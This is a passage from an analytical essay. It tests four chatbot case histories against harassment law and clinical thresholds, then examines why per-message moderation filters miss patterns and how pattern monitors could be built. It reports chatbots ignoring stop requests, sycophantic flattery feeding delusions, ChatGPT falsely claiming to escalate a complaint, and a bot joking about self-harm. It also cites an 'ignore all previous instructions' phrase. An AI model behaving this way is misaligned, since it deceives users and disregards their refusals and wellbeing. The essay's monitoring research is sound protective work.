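| D: assistant flatters Marcus | 310 replies in 19 weeks | None | Low as harassment, though the harm is severe | Severe, at the end | None | Signs of illness in the chat, but no complaint | Easy, but he did not want to |

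None of the four histories contains a threat, so the English offence of putting people in fear of violence does not apply. California's criminal provision on repeated calls and messages requires an intent to annoy, and there is no evidence that anyone at the companies wanted to annoy the user. The remaining tests are the basic ban in the 1997 Act, California's civil harassment statute and the clinical thresholds.

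### A: flirting after a refusal

Ruth has the strongest claim in English law. The messages are clearly connected, she refused them plainly, and from 12 June the company had her refusal in an email as well as in its database. *Ferguson* left some doubt about whether a company knows what only its software has received, but the email largely removes it. A litigation expert at the law firm Pinsent Masons thought the customer's many complaints to British Gas were important in that case.

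The company's best argument is that the messages weren't serious enough. They were affectionate and there were only about ten a week, whereas Ms Roberts received 547 calls from a bank that had real power over her. Ruth could answer that romantic attention is harder to ignore than a call about an overdraft, especially when it comes from something she confides in. Twelve of the messages also reached her after she had closed the app, much as the bank's calls interrupted Ms Roberts. A judge would very probably let the claim go to trial. She would probably win because of the ignored email, but that is much less certain.

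The company would also ask why Ruth didn't delete the app. She could plausibly have been attached to the chatbot. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study which found that some users grieve when a company updates their companion's personality. One Replika reviewer quoted by Namvarpour and colleagues had used the app as a listener "when I had no one else" and found its turn towards sex painful. Someone in that position would lose their listener by deleting the app. The company might reply that changing the chatbot would upset other users, but it could stop the flirting for Ruth alone.

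If she won, her damages could include the cost of counselling, but an injunction might help her more. Under the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997*, a claimant can sue over an expected breach as well as an actual one, so she need not wait for more messages. Breaking such an injunction without a reasonable excuse is a crime, which would give the company a much stronger reason to ensure that requests to stop work than a few thousand pounds in damages would.

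Renewed consent is the fact most likely to reverse the English verdict. If Ruth had switched the app to its romantic-partner setting on 5 June and flirted back, most of the later messages would have been welcome, and the count would start again only when she next refused. A joke in reply would be much weaker evidence of consent, since people are often polite to chatbots they want to get away from.

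In California she would probably lose, because the civil statute requires a knowing and wilful series of acts with a continuing purpose, and a missed email looks more like neglect. An internal message could reverse that if it showed that Ruth's company had decided to leave the flirting on after refusals because it sold upgrades. (Some Replika users complained of advances that led to a subscription offer.) Ruth could then point to a human purpose behind all thirty messages. She would still have to prove substantial emotional distress by clear and convincing evidence, and a diary and three weeks of poor sleep might not be enough.

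Ruth's twelve notifications exceed the minimum of ten intrusions in the clinical definition used by Mullen and colleagues, but they span slightly less than the four weeks it also requires. Her case would meet the definition if the notifications continued until the end of June. The Australian community survey used a shorter period of two weeks but counted only intrusions that frightened the victim, and dreading another compliment isn't quite the same as fear. Leymann's definition fits worst, since it requires six months of hostile communication and the chatbot was never hostile. A clinician who saw Ruth in June would presumably treat her insomnia whether or not her case met any of these definitions.

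### B: advice to rest, again and again

Many people have complained about treatment like Owen's, though it may look trivial. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that hundreds of Reddit users have described Claude telling them to go to sleep. Claude often repeated the advice several times, and one user received it for the third time in a night. Some people found this thoughtful, but others were annoyed, partly because Claude often had the time wrong and told them to go to bed at half past eight in the morning.

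According to Entrepreneur, some ChatGPT users complained that GPT-5.2 Instant's repeated reminders to "take a breath" made them feel "infantilized" when they only wanted information, and some cancelled their subscriptions. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *ChatGPT Needs to Stop Simulating Empathy by Overwriting the User’s Voice* had asked ChatGPT to stop describing their feelings, and was upset that its answer went on to comment on whether those feelings were right. The forum complaint is closer to Owen's because it mentions an ignored request to stop.

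Anthropic staff member Sam McAllister called the sleep advice a "bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. OpenAI admitted in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), a product announcement from March, that the previous model could seem overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. The new version used fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." OpenAI also noted that users can adjust the warmth of ChatGPT's replies in the settings.

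Companies still encourage people to take breaks. In July 2026 Anthropic introduced Reflection, a beta dashboard that shows people how they use Claude and can remind them to log off (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic’s Reflection Beta Tracks Your Claude Habits*). Reminders from a dashboard seem much less likely to annoy anyone than the same advice inserted into an answer about invoices, at least if the user can turn them off.

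Repeated wellbeing advice could plausibly distress some people. Advice to see a counsellor implies that something is wrong with the user. If he says he is fine and hears it again, he may conclude that the chatbot doesn't believe him, which could be especially painful for someone whose doctors or relatives have dismissed real complaints as symptoms. Repetition might also teach users to skip the advice, even when they need it. But the published complaints are evidence of annoyance and lost customers, and people who found the advice helpful had less reason to post. Nobody seems to have measured whether the advice leaves people anxious or unhappy after the conversation ends.

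There is also a good reason for some of this advice. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes training ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help and having it suggest breaks during very long sessions. If Owen had written that he wanted to die, the company would have a strong defence even if the assistant had kept mentioning help after he refused it.

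But a good purpose doesn't justify every repetition. The bank in *Roberts* had a genuine debt to discuss, and it still had to stop calling once further calls could achieve nothing. Unlike Ms Roberts's debt, which stayed the same between calls, a user's state of mind can get worse, so a new sign of danger could reasonably justify new advice after a refusal. A broken spreadsheet formula isn't a sign of danger, so the assistant had little reason to repeat the advice to Owen 42 times.

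The company would also have to say whether it intended the advice. If it didn't, it is hard to claim that it was pursuing Owen's welfare. If it did, the welfare argument is stronger, but so is Owen's argument that somebody chose to ignore his requests. The cause of the sleep advice is uncertain. Experts interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez suggested phrases learned in training, a hidden system prompt, or a tendency to wrap up when the context window is nearly full. Companies sometimes add such instructions deliberately. When Anthropic gave Claude a memory, it added language about users becoming dependent, which the commentary *AI craziness mitigation efforts* criticised as a poor solution to a misplaced concern.

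Even so, Owen would probably lose in England, because 42 suggestions to rest are annoying but not oppressive. According to a High Court judgment published by the National Archives, harassment must be "significantly more than the annoyance and bother" of living near other people. Owen could switch to another assistant in an afternoon, and the history contains no evidence that the advice affected his health.

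The conclusion could reverse if Owen had once told the assistant about a stay in a psychiatric hospital and it kept bringing that up when he disagreed with it about a spreadsheet. Even if gentle in tone, the replies would treat an ordinary disagreement as a symptom, and a judge might well find forty of them oppressive. His case would be stronger still if his employer required him to use the assistant and had ignored his complaints, since he could not easily stop using it.

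In California, the company's legitimate purpose and his lack of substantial distress would each defeat his claim. He would need evidence that staff kept the advice despite knowing that it was useless to people like him and was making him ill. That would be hard to prove, and the public record is evidence against it, since OpenAI and Anthropic both treated the habit as something to fix.

Owen has a stronger case than Ruth by the clinical numbers, which shows that a count alone settles little. He received 42 unwelcome replies over more than five weeks, so he would meet the threshold of ten intrusions over four weeks if each reply counted as one. They probably shouldn't count, because each was part of an answer he had asked for. If the assistant had sent the same advice as notifications while he was doing something else, he would meet the threshold, though he still wouldn't resemble the stalking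 victims the researchers had in mind. His case doesn't meet two of Leymann's criteria, because the advice wasn't hostile and lasted less than six months.

### C: ironic praise under one user's posts

The bot commented publicly on Ling's posts, and she had never started a conversation with it, so the company can't argue that she invited the comments by doing so. Posting a photo of a cake isn't a request for the platform's own software to make fun of it, even if the company points out that she chose to post on a public platform.

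Comment Robert, a real bot on the Chinese platform Weibo, behaves somewhat like this. It picks posts to reply to without being asked, and had more than 1.7 million followers by June 2025. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,946 exchanges that users had submitted to an account called the Robert Victims Alliance. Many people liked the bot and gave it affectionate nicknames. Others were angry or disappointed, often because they found it sarcastic or insincere. According to the paper, Robert in some cases "appeared to harass users" by repeatedly answering harmless posts with exaggerated praise or irony.

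This is the best evidence that polite comments from a social bot can feel like mockery. But people chose which exchanges to submit, and may have preferred the funniest or most upsetting ones. Chen and colleagues also don't report how many users received repeated comments, or how many comments each user received. Some of Robert's replies were not mild, including one from an earlier version that joked about self-harm to a user whose razor blades had been confiscated. A reply like that in Ling's history would matter a great deal by itself.

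Ling's main difficulty is showing that she was targeted. English courts generally expect harassment to be aimed at the claimant, and Robert's comments are reportedly random. If Ling's bot had a random 1% chance of commenting on each post, she could expect 0.4 comments on 40 posts, so the 24 she received cannot be bad luck.

A shorter run of comments could happen by chance. Among users with 40 posts, about one in 20,000 would get five or more comments by chance, so a platform with a hundred million such users would have nearly 5,000 of these cases. Each of these users might feel singled out, although the software had treated them like everyone else. They would have trouble proving harassment unless they had asked the bot to stop. Once a user has asked, the company has a reason to treat that user differently, and random selection is a much weaker excuse for further comments.

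Ling's own numbers show that something in the system favoured her posts. Perhaps it selected posts likely to attract replies, and her annoyed answers attracted replies. This could have happened without anyone choosing her by name. The English test depends on what a reasonable person with the company's information would think, and that information includes 24 comments under one user's posts and a public request to stop.

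Her claim would probably survive an application to strike it out, but it is weaker than Ruth's. Some readers would find the comments funny, and embarrassment over a cake may not be grave enough to be criminal. Her colleagues' jokes help her claim, since an audience makes mockery worse. The Act's list of conduct associated with stalking also helps, because it includes publishing statements about a person. But conduct on that list counts as stalking only if the whole series already amounts to harassment, so she would still have to prove gravity.

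If Ling had tagged those 24 posts with a hashtag that invites the bot to comment, the verdict would be the opposite. The hashtag would explain why the bot kept choosing her and suggest that she wanted it to. Her request on 9 March would still matter, but if she kept adding the hashtag afterwards, the company could reasonably argue that she had changed her mind.

Users who each received only a comment or two might want to combine their complaints. The Act covers conduct that harasses two or more people only if the person responsible intends to persuade somebody to do something they need not do, or to stop doing something they are entitled to do. A claimant could argue that a platform runs its bot to persuade people to post more, which nobody is obliged to do. That would be an ambitious use of a provision about pressuring people, and the claimants would still have to show that the comments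 were harassment rather than just irritating.

Ling would probably lose in California. The platform would say that its bot exists to entertain people, which is a legitimate purpose, and that public jokes are protected speech. She would have a much better case if she could show from the platform's records that staff had noticed her distress and kept the bot on her posts because the arguments drew readers. Even then, she would need to prove substantial distress.

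Hers is the only history that fairly clearly meets one of the clinical thresholds. After her request, the bot initiated twenty unwelcome communications over seven weeks, and Mullen and colleagues required at least ten over at least four weeks. But they chose that threshold to study serious cases, not to separate stalking from teasing, and few clinicians would say that a joke-telling bot had stalked her. She does not meet the survey's stricter requirement of fear. That could change, most obviously if the bot made a comment suggesting that it knew where she was.

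Chen and colleagues recommend giving people an easy way to opt out of such a bot. An opt-out would have solved most of Ling's problem by 10 March. It would also simplify later cases, because any comment after an opt-out would need an explanation.

### D: months of welcome flattery

Marcus has the weakest harassment claim of the four, although he suffered the worst harm. Harassment is unwanted conduct, and he wanted the chatbot's praise. He returned for it and rated it highly.

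Real users have also liked flattery that worried other people. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* that a series of updates in April 2025 had made GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, excessively enthusiastic, apparently by accident. OpenAI withdrew the update, but many users had enjoyed it, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT isn’t just hyping you up*. One said it felt "like it's my bestie".

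A New York Times investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while using ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died, Fortune reports. The figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused the crises or how common they are among its users. In one case, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks's belief that the world's fate was in his hands for nearly a month. Adler (2025) read the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

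A lawyer for Marcus could argue that he never really consented. He may have thought the assistant had weighed his theory and found it brilliant, when it would have praised almost anyone's. Consent based on a false belief is not informed, so perhaps the replies were unwelcome all along. This is a reasonable moral argument, and it might support a claim that the company deceived him. But it fits harassment law poorly, because that law looks at what a reasonable person would have thought at the time. Someone reading the history in March would have seen many thumbs-up and no objection, and might have been alarmed for Marcus but wouldn't have thought anyone was harassing him.

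Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that in March 2025 OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Such emails could help to show that a company should have foreseen a danger, which matters for negligence. But they are poor evidence that the company knew its replies were unwelcome, because the people who wrote them were delighted.

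Marcus's claim would therefore fail under the English Act and, for the same reason, under California's civil statute, which covers conduct that alarms, annoys or harasses its target. He meets none of the clinical thresholds either. If he filled in the Negative Acts Questionnaire about the assistant in April, he would probably score 22, the lowest possible total. A claim for negligence or defective design would suit him much better, particularly because he needed hospital treatment, but he would have to show that the flattery contributed to his illness.

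A chatbot that reliably obeyed stop requests would have spared Ruth, Owen and Ling nearly all of their unwelcome messages, but it would not have helped Marcus, who never asked it to stop. Protecting him would have required the assistant to disagree with him while he was enjoying its agreement, or a person to notice that he was getting ill.

An earlier instruction could reverse the verdict. Suppose Marcus has bipolar disorder and, while well in January, wrote, "If I start talking about a great discovery, don't encourage me." Each flattering reply in May would then go against a standing request to stop, even though he enjoyed the reply at the time. The company could argue that he had changed his mind. He could answer that he made the request because he expected to change his mind when ill, and that a reasonable person who had read it would not take his enthusiasm as permission. No court seems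 to have decided such a case about a chatbot. Marcus would still have trouble showing that the replies were grave enough to be harassment, but he could at least point to a series of unwelcome ones.

A lawsuit in California comes close to these facts. Michael Lines allegedly told ChatGPT that he had bipolar disorder, named his medication and said he feared he was having a delusion. According to Brinsa's *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow*, GPT-4o allegedly affirmed that he was Jesus, and the exchanges continued even after he survived an overdose. Disclosing such a fear makes it much harder for a company to rely on what the user later seemed to welcome, though it isn't quite the same as telling the chatbot not to encourage the delusion.

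If Marcus recovered and told the assistant to stop, only the replies after then would clearly be unwelcome. He should also write to the company. When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know, and it falsely replied that it was escalating the conversation for review. A user who believed this might wait weeks for an answer while nobody at the company knew about the complaint.

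## What a filter that reads one message at a time can see

Staff at chatbot companies read very few chats, so the companies rely mostly on software to detect problems. Many use a per-message filter, which scores each message by itself. Such a filter would probably have flagged almost nothing in the chat histories of Ruth, Owen, Ling and Marcus, because messages like "Goodnight, gorgeous" and "Now get some rest" contain no abuse.

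### From text to score to action

OpenAI's moderation service is a typical example. An application sends it a piece of text, such as a chatbot's reply, and the service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. It also marks each category as true or false, and flags the text if it seems harmful.

The developer decides whether the application then hides the reply, sends it to a human reviewer, restricts the account or does nothing. OpenAI's moderation guide advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block, partly because a good refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. If the application shows a reply word by word, the scores arrive only after the last word, when the user may already have read it.

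Each score measures the model's confidence that the text belongs in the category, not how severe the text is. An obvious but trivial insult could score higher than a veiled threat. Microsoft's equivalent, Azure AI Content Safety, instead rates severity on a scale from safe to high.

Developers also choose where to put the filter. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, tested Azure's filter on 1,250 single exchanges about sex, hate, violence and self-harm. Users got the most useful answers when the filter checked only the chatbot's replies, but they saw fewer harmful answers when it also checked their own messages. The researchers also tried rewriting flagged replies and checking them again. Most of the rewritten replies passed, though some on sensitive subjects left out information about where to get help.

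In that study, a reply counts as useful if the user sees it and it is harmless and relevant. Recommending soup to a woman who has asked about lunch would easily meet that standard. If she had told the chatbot to stop bringing up her figure and it still mentioned it in thirty such replies, the study's method would count all thirty as useful.

### Thirty scores of 0.15

Suppose the filter gives each of the chatbot's thirty remarks about the woman's weight a harassment score of 0.15, which is probably generous for a polite comment about lunch. The company flags anything that scores at least 0.5. Writing *s* for a reply's score, the rule is:

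flag the reply if *s* ≥ 0.5

Each of the thirty remarks scores 0.15, below the filter's threshold of 0.5, so the filter flags none of them. The scores total 4.5, nine times the threshold, but the filter doesn't add them. It has no record of the earlier remarks, so it treats the thirtieth like the first.

The company could lower the threshold to 0.1, which would flag all thirty, but also every other message that scores at least 0.1. If the app sends ten million harmless messages a day and 1% of them score that high, the company would get 100,000 false alarms a day. If each reviewer could check 500 a day, it would need 200 reviewers.

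Even with unlimited reviewers, a lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem. A man who has asked his chatbot to help him stick to a diet might get the same question about the scale that the woman got, word for word. A filter that reads only the reply must give both messages the same score, so any threshold that flags hers also flags his. Her message is unwelcome because she asked the chatbot to stop, and that request appears nowhere in the reply. A more accurate filter would have the same difficulty if it also read only the reply.

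### Reading more of the conversation

The obvious remedy is to give the filter some of the preceding conversation. Some classifiers, such as Meta's open model Llama Guard, are built to classify the latest message in light of earlier ones. OpenAI's service can score a standalone text, or it can return separate results for the model's input and output along with a newly generated reply. A developer could include several earlier messages in a standalone text, but the score would then apply to the whole passage and not just the reply.

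Context would help when a refusal and the reply that ignores it are close together. If a user writes "please stop flirting" and the chatbot answers with a compliment, a filter that reads both messages has the evidence it needs. But if the woman and her chatbot exchange forty messages every evening, a filter that reads only the previous twenty will no longer be reading her request to stop by the end of the evening. For the rest of the three weeks, it would see only a friendly chatbot talking about food. A notification that opens a new chat, like some of the messages Ruth might have received, could have no preceding conversation for the filter to read.

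The filter also needs a category that covers ignoring a refusal. OpenAI defines its harassment category as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target". A second category, for threatening harassment, adds violence or serious harm. Neither definition includes repetition, refusal or distress, which are central to harassment in law and in clinical research. OpenAI uses the word for a kind of language, which is reasonable for a filter. But a company that told a court its filter had found no harassment would be using the word in a different sense from the judge.

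OpenAI's self-harm category might cover the woman's case better, because it includes content that encourages eating disorders. A filter could flag a reply that urged her to skip meals, but it probably would not flag one that recommended the lighter of two lunches unless it also had information about her illness.

Filters make mistakes even on the language they are designed to find. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the model's performance on text from public datasets. The measure combines precision (the share of flagged texts that belong in the category) with recall (the share of texts in the category that the filter flags) across all possible thresholds, and a perfect filter would score 1. The model scored 0.950 for sexual content and 0.832 for harassment, but only 0.637 for threatening harassment, the lowest of the 13 categories. This measure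 tends to be lower for rarer content, so comparing categories is a little unfair. The tests date from September 2024, and OpenAI reports no test of whether the model could recognise a series of mild messages.

### Polite mockery on Weibo

The study of Comment Robert, a bot that comments on Weibo posts without being asked, is the best evidence of what a filter can miss in practice. Chen and colleagues split each of the study's 3,946 exchanges from 2024, where possible, into the user's original post, Robert's comment and the user's reflection on that comment.

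The researchers scored Robert's comments with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic or insulting. Average scores for toxicity and insult were consistently low, though the paper doesn't give the figures. The researchers then read a subsample by hand, focusing on cases where the user had expressed discomfort, anger or distress, especially if the comment had scored low. In doing so, they found the repeated praise that felt like mockery to some users, which they call "covert toxicity".

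The paper also gives Robert's joke about self-harm as an example of what the tool could not reliably catch, but missing that joke is a different kind of mistake from missing the repeated praise. Most people would recognise the joke as dangerous as soon as they read it, so a better filter could catch it. Each compliment, however, might be harmless by itself, and a perfect per-message filter would be right to give it a low score.

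The users' reflections show that reactions to a comment depend heavily on the person. The researchers used a separate tool from Baidu, a Chinese technology company, to measure the sentiment of all three parts. Many users who had posted something gloomy sounded more cheerful after Robert's comment. Others started out positive and ended up angry or frustrated, even when the comment was supportive. A filter that reads only the comment can't predict how the user will react.

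Users chose what to submit and the researchers deliberately looked for misses, so the results can't show the filter's error rate. The average could also be low even if a few scores were high. The researchers acknowledge that automated tools handle informal Chinese poorly, so some of the low scores may be due to slang rather than the limits of reading one comment at a time.

### High scores without a victim

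A high harassment score doesn't show who the message targets. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) studied this in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, using about 1.5 million English messages that people wrote to 25 language models between April and August 2023. Each message came with labels from OpenAI's moderation system at the time, which had flagged 16,484 for harassment or hate.

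The researchers also searched the messages for word patterns that suggested hostility towards the assistant, such as insults addressed to "you". This search matched only about a fifth of the messages the moderation system had flagged, so the two methods probably didn't measure the same thing.

To find out why, the team took 223 messages that only the moderation system had flagged for harassment or hate, and had a Claude model judge whether each was aimed at the assistant. Only 18 (8.1%) were. Most of the others asked the assistant to produce something offensive, such as a racist joke. One researcher judged 22 of the messages without seeing the model's answers and agreed with it on every one. Of the messages that both methods had flagged, 35% were aimed at the assistant, and the rest were mostly erotica and role-play full of swearing.

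Some users tried to pressure the assistant into breaking its rules, for example by telling it to ignore all previous instructions. The word search could find these messages, but a filter for toxic content generally can't, because they may not contain any rude words. Such a filter would have much the same difficulty with a chatbot that politely refuses to drop a subject.

The 8.1% figure shouldn't be applied to chatbots' replies today. It describes what users wrote to models, mostly on a site for comparing them, where many people try to provoke a bad answer. OpenAI has also replaced the moderation model since then. But the reason the figure was low still holds. The score depends on offensive content, and the same sentence can be aimed at the user, a celebrity or a character in a story.

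A harassment score doesn't show whether a reply was directed at the user, which was the first of the six questions for reading a chat history. A novelist who asks for thirty lines of dialogue for a school bully could generate thirty flags without anyone being harassed, while the chatbot's thirty remarks to the woman generate none. A crude pattern monitor that only added up each user's scores would make the novelist look like the victim.

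### Hundreds of flags and no action

A filter may flag a conversation many times without anyone acting on the flags. Two lawsuits over suicides allege that companies' filters repeatedly flagged conversations with general-purpose assistants and that the companies let the conversations continue. The flags were for self-harm or other sensitive content, not harassment, so these cases are evidence about how companies respond to flags, not about mild replies.

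Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI alleges that the company's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, with these scores:

| Confidence that the message concerned self-harm | Messages | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 377 | 100% |
| Over 50% | 181 | 48% |
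| Over 90% | 23 | 6% |

If the counts are right, more than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, so the threshold must have been lower than the one in the woman's example. A company that acted only on scores over 90% would still have had 23 occasions to step in. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text.

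The complaint also alleges that on the last night, Raine sent a photograph showing preparations for suicide, and the moderation system gave it a self-harm score of 0%. Anyone who had read the preceding months of conversation would have understood the picture. The family says OpenAI could analyse whole conversations and could have recognised the crisis by doing so.

According to the complaint, OpenAI claimed in its documentation that its filter could detect self-harm with up to 99.8% accuracy. Such figures can mislead when the content is rare. If two in every thousand messages concern self-harm, a filter that never flags anything is right 99.8% of the time.

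The family makes a similar criticism of how OpenAI tested the model itself. It cites OpenAI's published results for GPT-4o, the model Raine used, on requests for self-harm instructions. The model scored 100% on single prompts but 73.5% on conversations with several turns. The longer tests may have contained harder requests, so length might not explain the whole drop. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

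In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that OpenAI also suggested misuse of ChatGPT could have contributed to his death. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, an aggregator's summary, describes the filing as a general denial. In California, a general denial disputes every allegation in a complaint, so the family would have to prove them all, including the flag counts.

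OpenAI's account and the family's could both be largely true. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times while no other part of the system intervenes. Some of those recommendations may be among the 377 flagged messages, because a reply that urges someone not to harm himself still discusses self-harm. The family's total doesn't separate Raine's messages from ChatGPT's, and anyone using flags as evidence of what a chatbot did to a user would need that breakdown.

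The other case concerns Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died in October 2025 after two months of conversations with Gemini. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports that his father sued Google in March 2026. According to the Miami Herald, the lawsuit alleges that Google flagged the account 38 times in five weeks and never restricted it. IBTimes UK describes the flags as "sensitive query" markers. The name suggests they recorded what Gavalas asked, so they may show little about how Gemini answered.

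Google told CBS News that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. Neither this statement nor Google's request to dismiss the case, which takes the allegations as true for now, contradicts the flag count. Google's main argument, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), is that people cannot sue over its editorial judgements about when Gemini should refuse to respond. If a court agreed, it could be hard to hold a company liable for letting a conversation continue after a flag.

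Companies sometimes act on flags. OpenAI flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations for a disturbing interest in extreme violence and suspended her account, but reportedly did not tell the police. She killed eight people in British Columbia in February 2026. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports that Google has since redesigned how Gemini directs users to a hotline when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm.

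A legal duty to respond to flags might make companies act more often, but it might also lead them to monitor less, to avoid learning anything that would oblige them to act. Lior, a law professor, raises this problem in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* and therefore suggests a narrow duty to warn, which would arise only after a system had flagged a user's behaviour and a person had reviewed it.

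That seems sensible for threats of violence, but it would not help the woman, because no filter flagged her chat and so nobody would review it. English harassment law might help her more. According to the provisional views in *Ferguson*, a company could not defend itself just by producing a moderation log with no flags.

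## Detecting a pattern across many messages

A per-message filter scores each message separately, so if a chatbot makes thirty remarks about a woman's weight, the filter doesn't add them up. A pattern monitor combines signals from many messages to the same user before it raises an alarm, so it could in principle detect the thirty remarks as a pattern. How well it does this depends on several design choices, most of which also affect how often it flags ordinary conversations.

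### Building a pattern monitor

The designer first has to choose which behaviours to detect. A classifier can usually recognise "comments on the user's body or diet" from a single reply, so that works better than "harassment", which nobody can recognise from one mild reply. *CompanionSafe* (2026) trained a classifier for companion chatbots on 16,846 examples, using a list of 13 safety categories. But users may ask a chatbot to stop doing almost anything, so no fixed list will be complete. A company could have a language model turn each stop request into a new behaviour to look for, such as "mentions the user's divorce".

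A classifier then scores every reply for each behaviour, and the monitor groups the flags by user. It should include replies from all of a user's chats, as well as notifications like the ones Ruth received. If the company runs several personas, the monitor should probably keep a total for each one as well as a combined total.

The designer also decides how much each flag counts. A simple rule would be:

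total = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃ + …

Here *f* is 1 if the classifier flags a reply and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is a weight that depends on whether the user has objected to that behaviour. Suppose the weight is 0 if the user has never objected, 1 after a thumbs-down and 3 after a stop request, and that the alarm goes off at 10. The chatbot's fourth flagged remark after the woman's stop request would then set off the alarm. Even if the classifier missed a quarter of the remarks, it would probably go off within the first week.

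The man who had asked for help with his diet would stay at 0 even if he got the same remarks, because each flag would have a weight of 0.

A weight of 0 makes sense only for behaviour that is harmless when the user welcomes it. Encouragement to skip meals is harmful even then, so it should count from the start. Marcus never objected to the flattery, so under this rule his total would still be 0 after 310 flattering replies. To protect someone like him, a company would have to count flattery whether or not he liked it.

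Old flags must eventually stop counting, or anyone who uses a chatbot for long enough will trigger an alert. *Improving Cyberbully Detection with User Interaction* (2020) found fairly short intervals between bullying comments on social media, which suggests that a short time window would catch many cases. But a chatbot mostly replies when the user writes, so the intervals between its messages largely reflect when the user opens the app. Owen got about seven unwelcome suggestions a week for nearly six weeks, and a monitor that checked one day at a time would have counted only one or two. It seems sensible to use both a window of a few days and one of several weeks. The user's request to stop should remain in effect longer than either window, because otherwise remarks that resumed after a month's break would not count.

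Another option is to have a language model judge the whole conversation. Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, tried this for signs of one-sided emotional attachment. Their evaluator made five separate judgements of each dialogue, and they compared three rules for how many had to agree before it raised a flag. They tested it on only 30 dialogues, all written by Claude, so the study shows little about real conversations. Still, a model that reads everything can detect a refusal and the replies that ignore it without anyone choosing weights. Rereading weeks of chat after every reply would be expensive, so a company could count flags first and have a model read the history only when the count is high.

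### Eight warning signs

The most detailed test of the counting approach comes from Microsoft. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar and colleagues argue that a company can't observe psychological harm directly, because it depends on the user's circumstances and may build up slowly. They therefore look for chatbot behavior that could plausibly lead to harm.

In four of the eight behaviours they chose, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, a personal history, a body or emotions. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presents itself as a substitute for human relationships, promises always to agree with the user, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

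None of the eight items on the list is harassment, and a detector for them would probably miss most of the unwelcome replies in the four constructed histories. Some of Ruth's messages might count as claims of emotion, but advice to rest and jokes about a cake match nothing on the list. The detector would also miss most of the flattery Marcus received, because "Most experts would need years to see this" is praise and not a promise to agree.

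To train their detectors, Akpinar and colleagues used software to write prompts and short scenarios designed to provoke each behaviour. They gave these to general-purpose models from several companies and collected 47,062 replies. A language model judged nearly every reply on all eight behaviours, voting three times on each. Only 2.7% of the resulting 373,873 labels marked a behaviour as present. One person then labelled a sample of 2,959 and agreed with the model on 92.4% of them.

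The researchers' best detector works in two stages. A simple statistical classifier first picks out replies that might show one of the behaviours, with a threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of the true cases in the data used to set it. A language model then judges those candidates, and the detector flags a reply only if both agree. The table gives the results on replies set aside for testing, averaged over the eight behaviours.

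| Detector | Precision | Recall | Language-model calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier alone | 0.76 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Language model alone | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0% |
| Two stages | 0.86 | 0.76 | 73% |

About 86% of the two-stage detector's flags were therefore correct, and it found about 76% of the true cases. Missing a quarter of them matters less to a pattern monitor than to a per-message filter, because if the misses were random, a detector with this recall would still flag about 23 of the thirty remarks the woman received. But the misses may not be random. A classifier that had never seen a polite remark about someone's figure could miss all thirty.

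The researchers also tested whether flags occur close together. They ran the detector on 6,237 replies from 705 real conversations that Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) had collected for *DelusionEval*, a test of how chatbots respond to people with delusions. The detector flagged 14.9% of the replies. After one reply showed a behaviour, the next was more likely than usual to show it too, ranging from 3.6 times as likely for claims of emotion to 7.3 times as likely for asking the user to stay. At 7.3 times, a behaviour that appeared in 2% of all replies would appear in nearly 15% of the replies that came right after a reply showing it.

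This is good evidence that counting over time adds information, but it may not mean that one such reply leads to the next. If a few conversations were full of declarations of love and the others had none, a declaration would usually follow another even if the replies within each conversation were in random order. Akpinar and colleagues also stress that flags are not proof of harm to any user. To find out which patterns predict harm, someone would have to follow users over time and measure how they were doing.

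### What long conversations do to the scores

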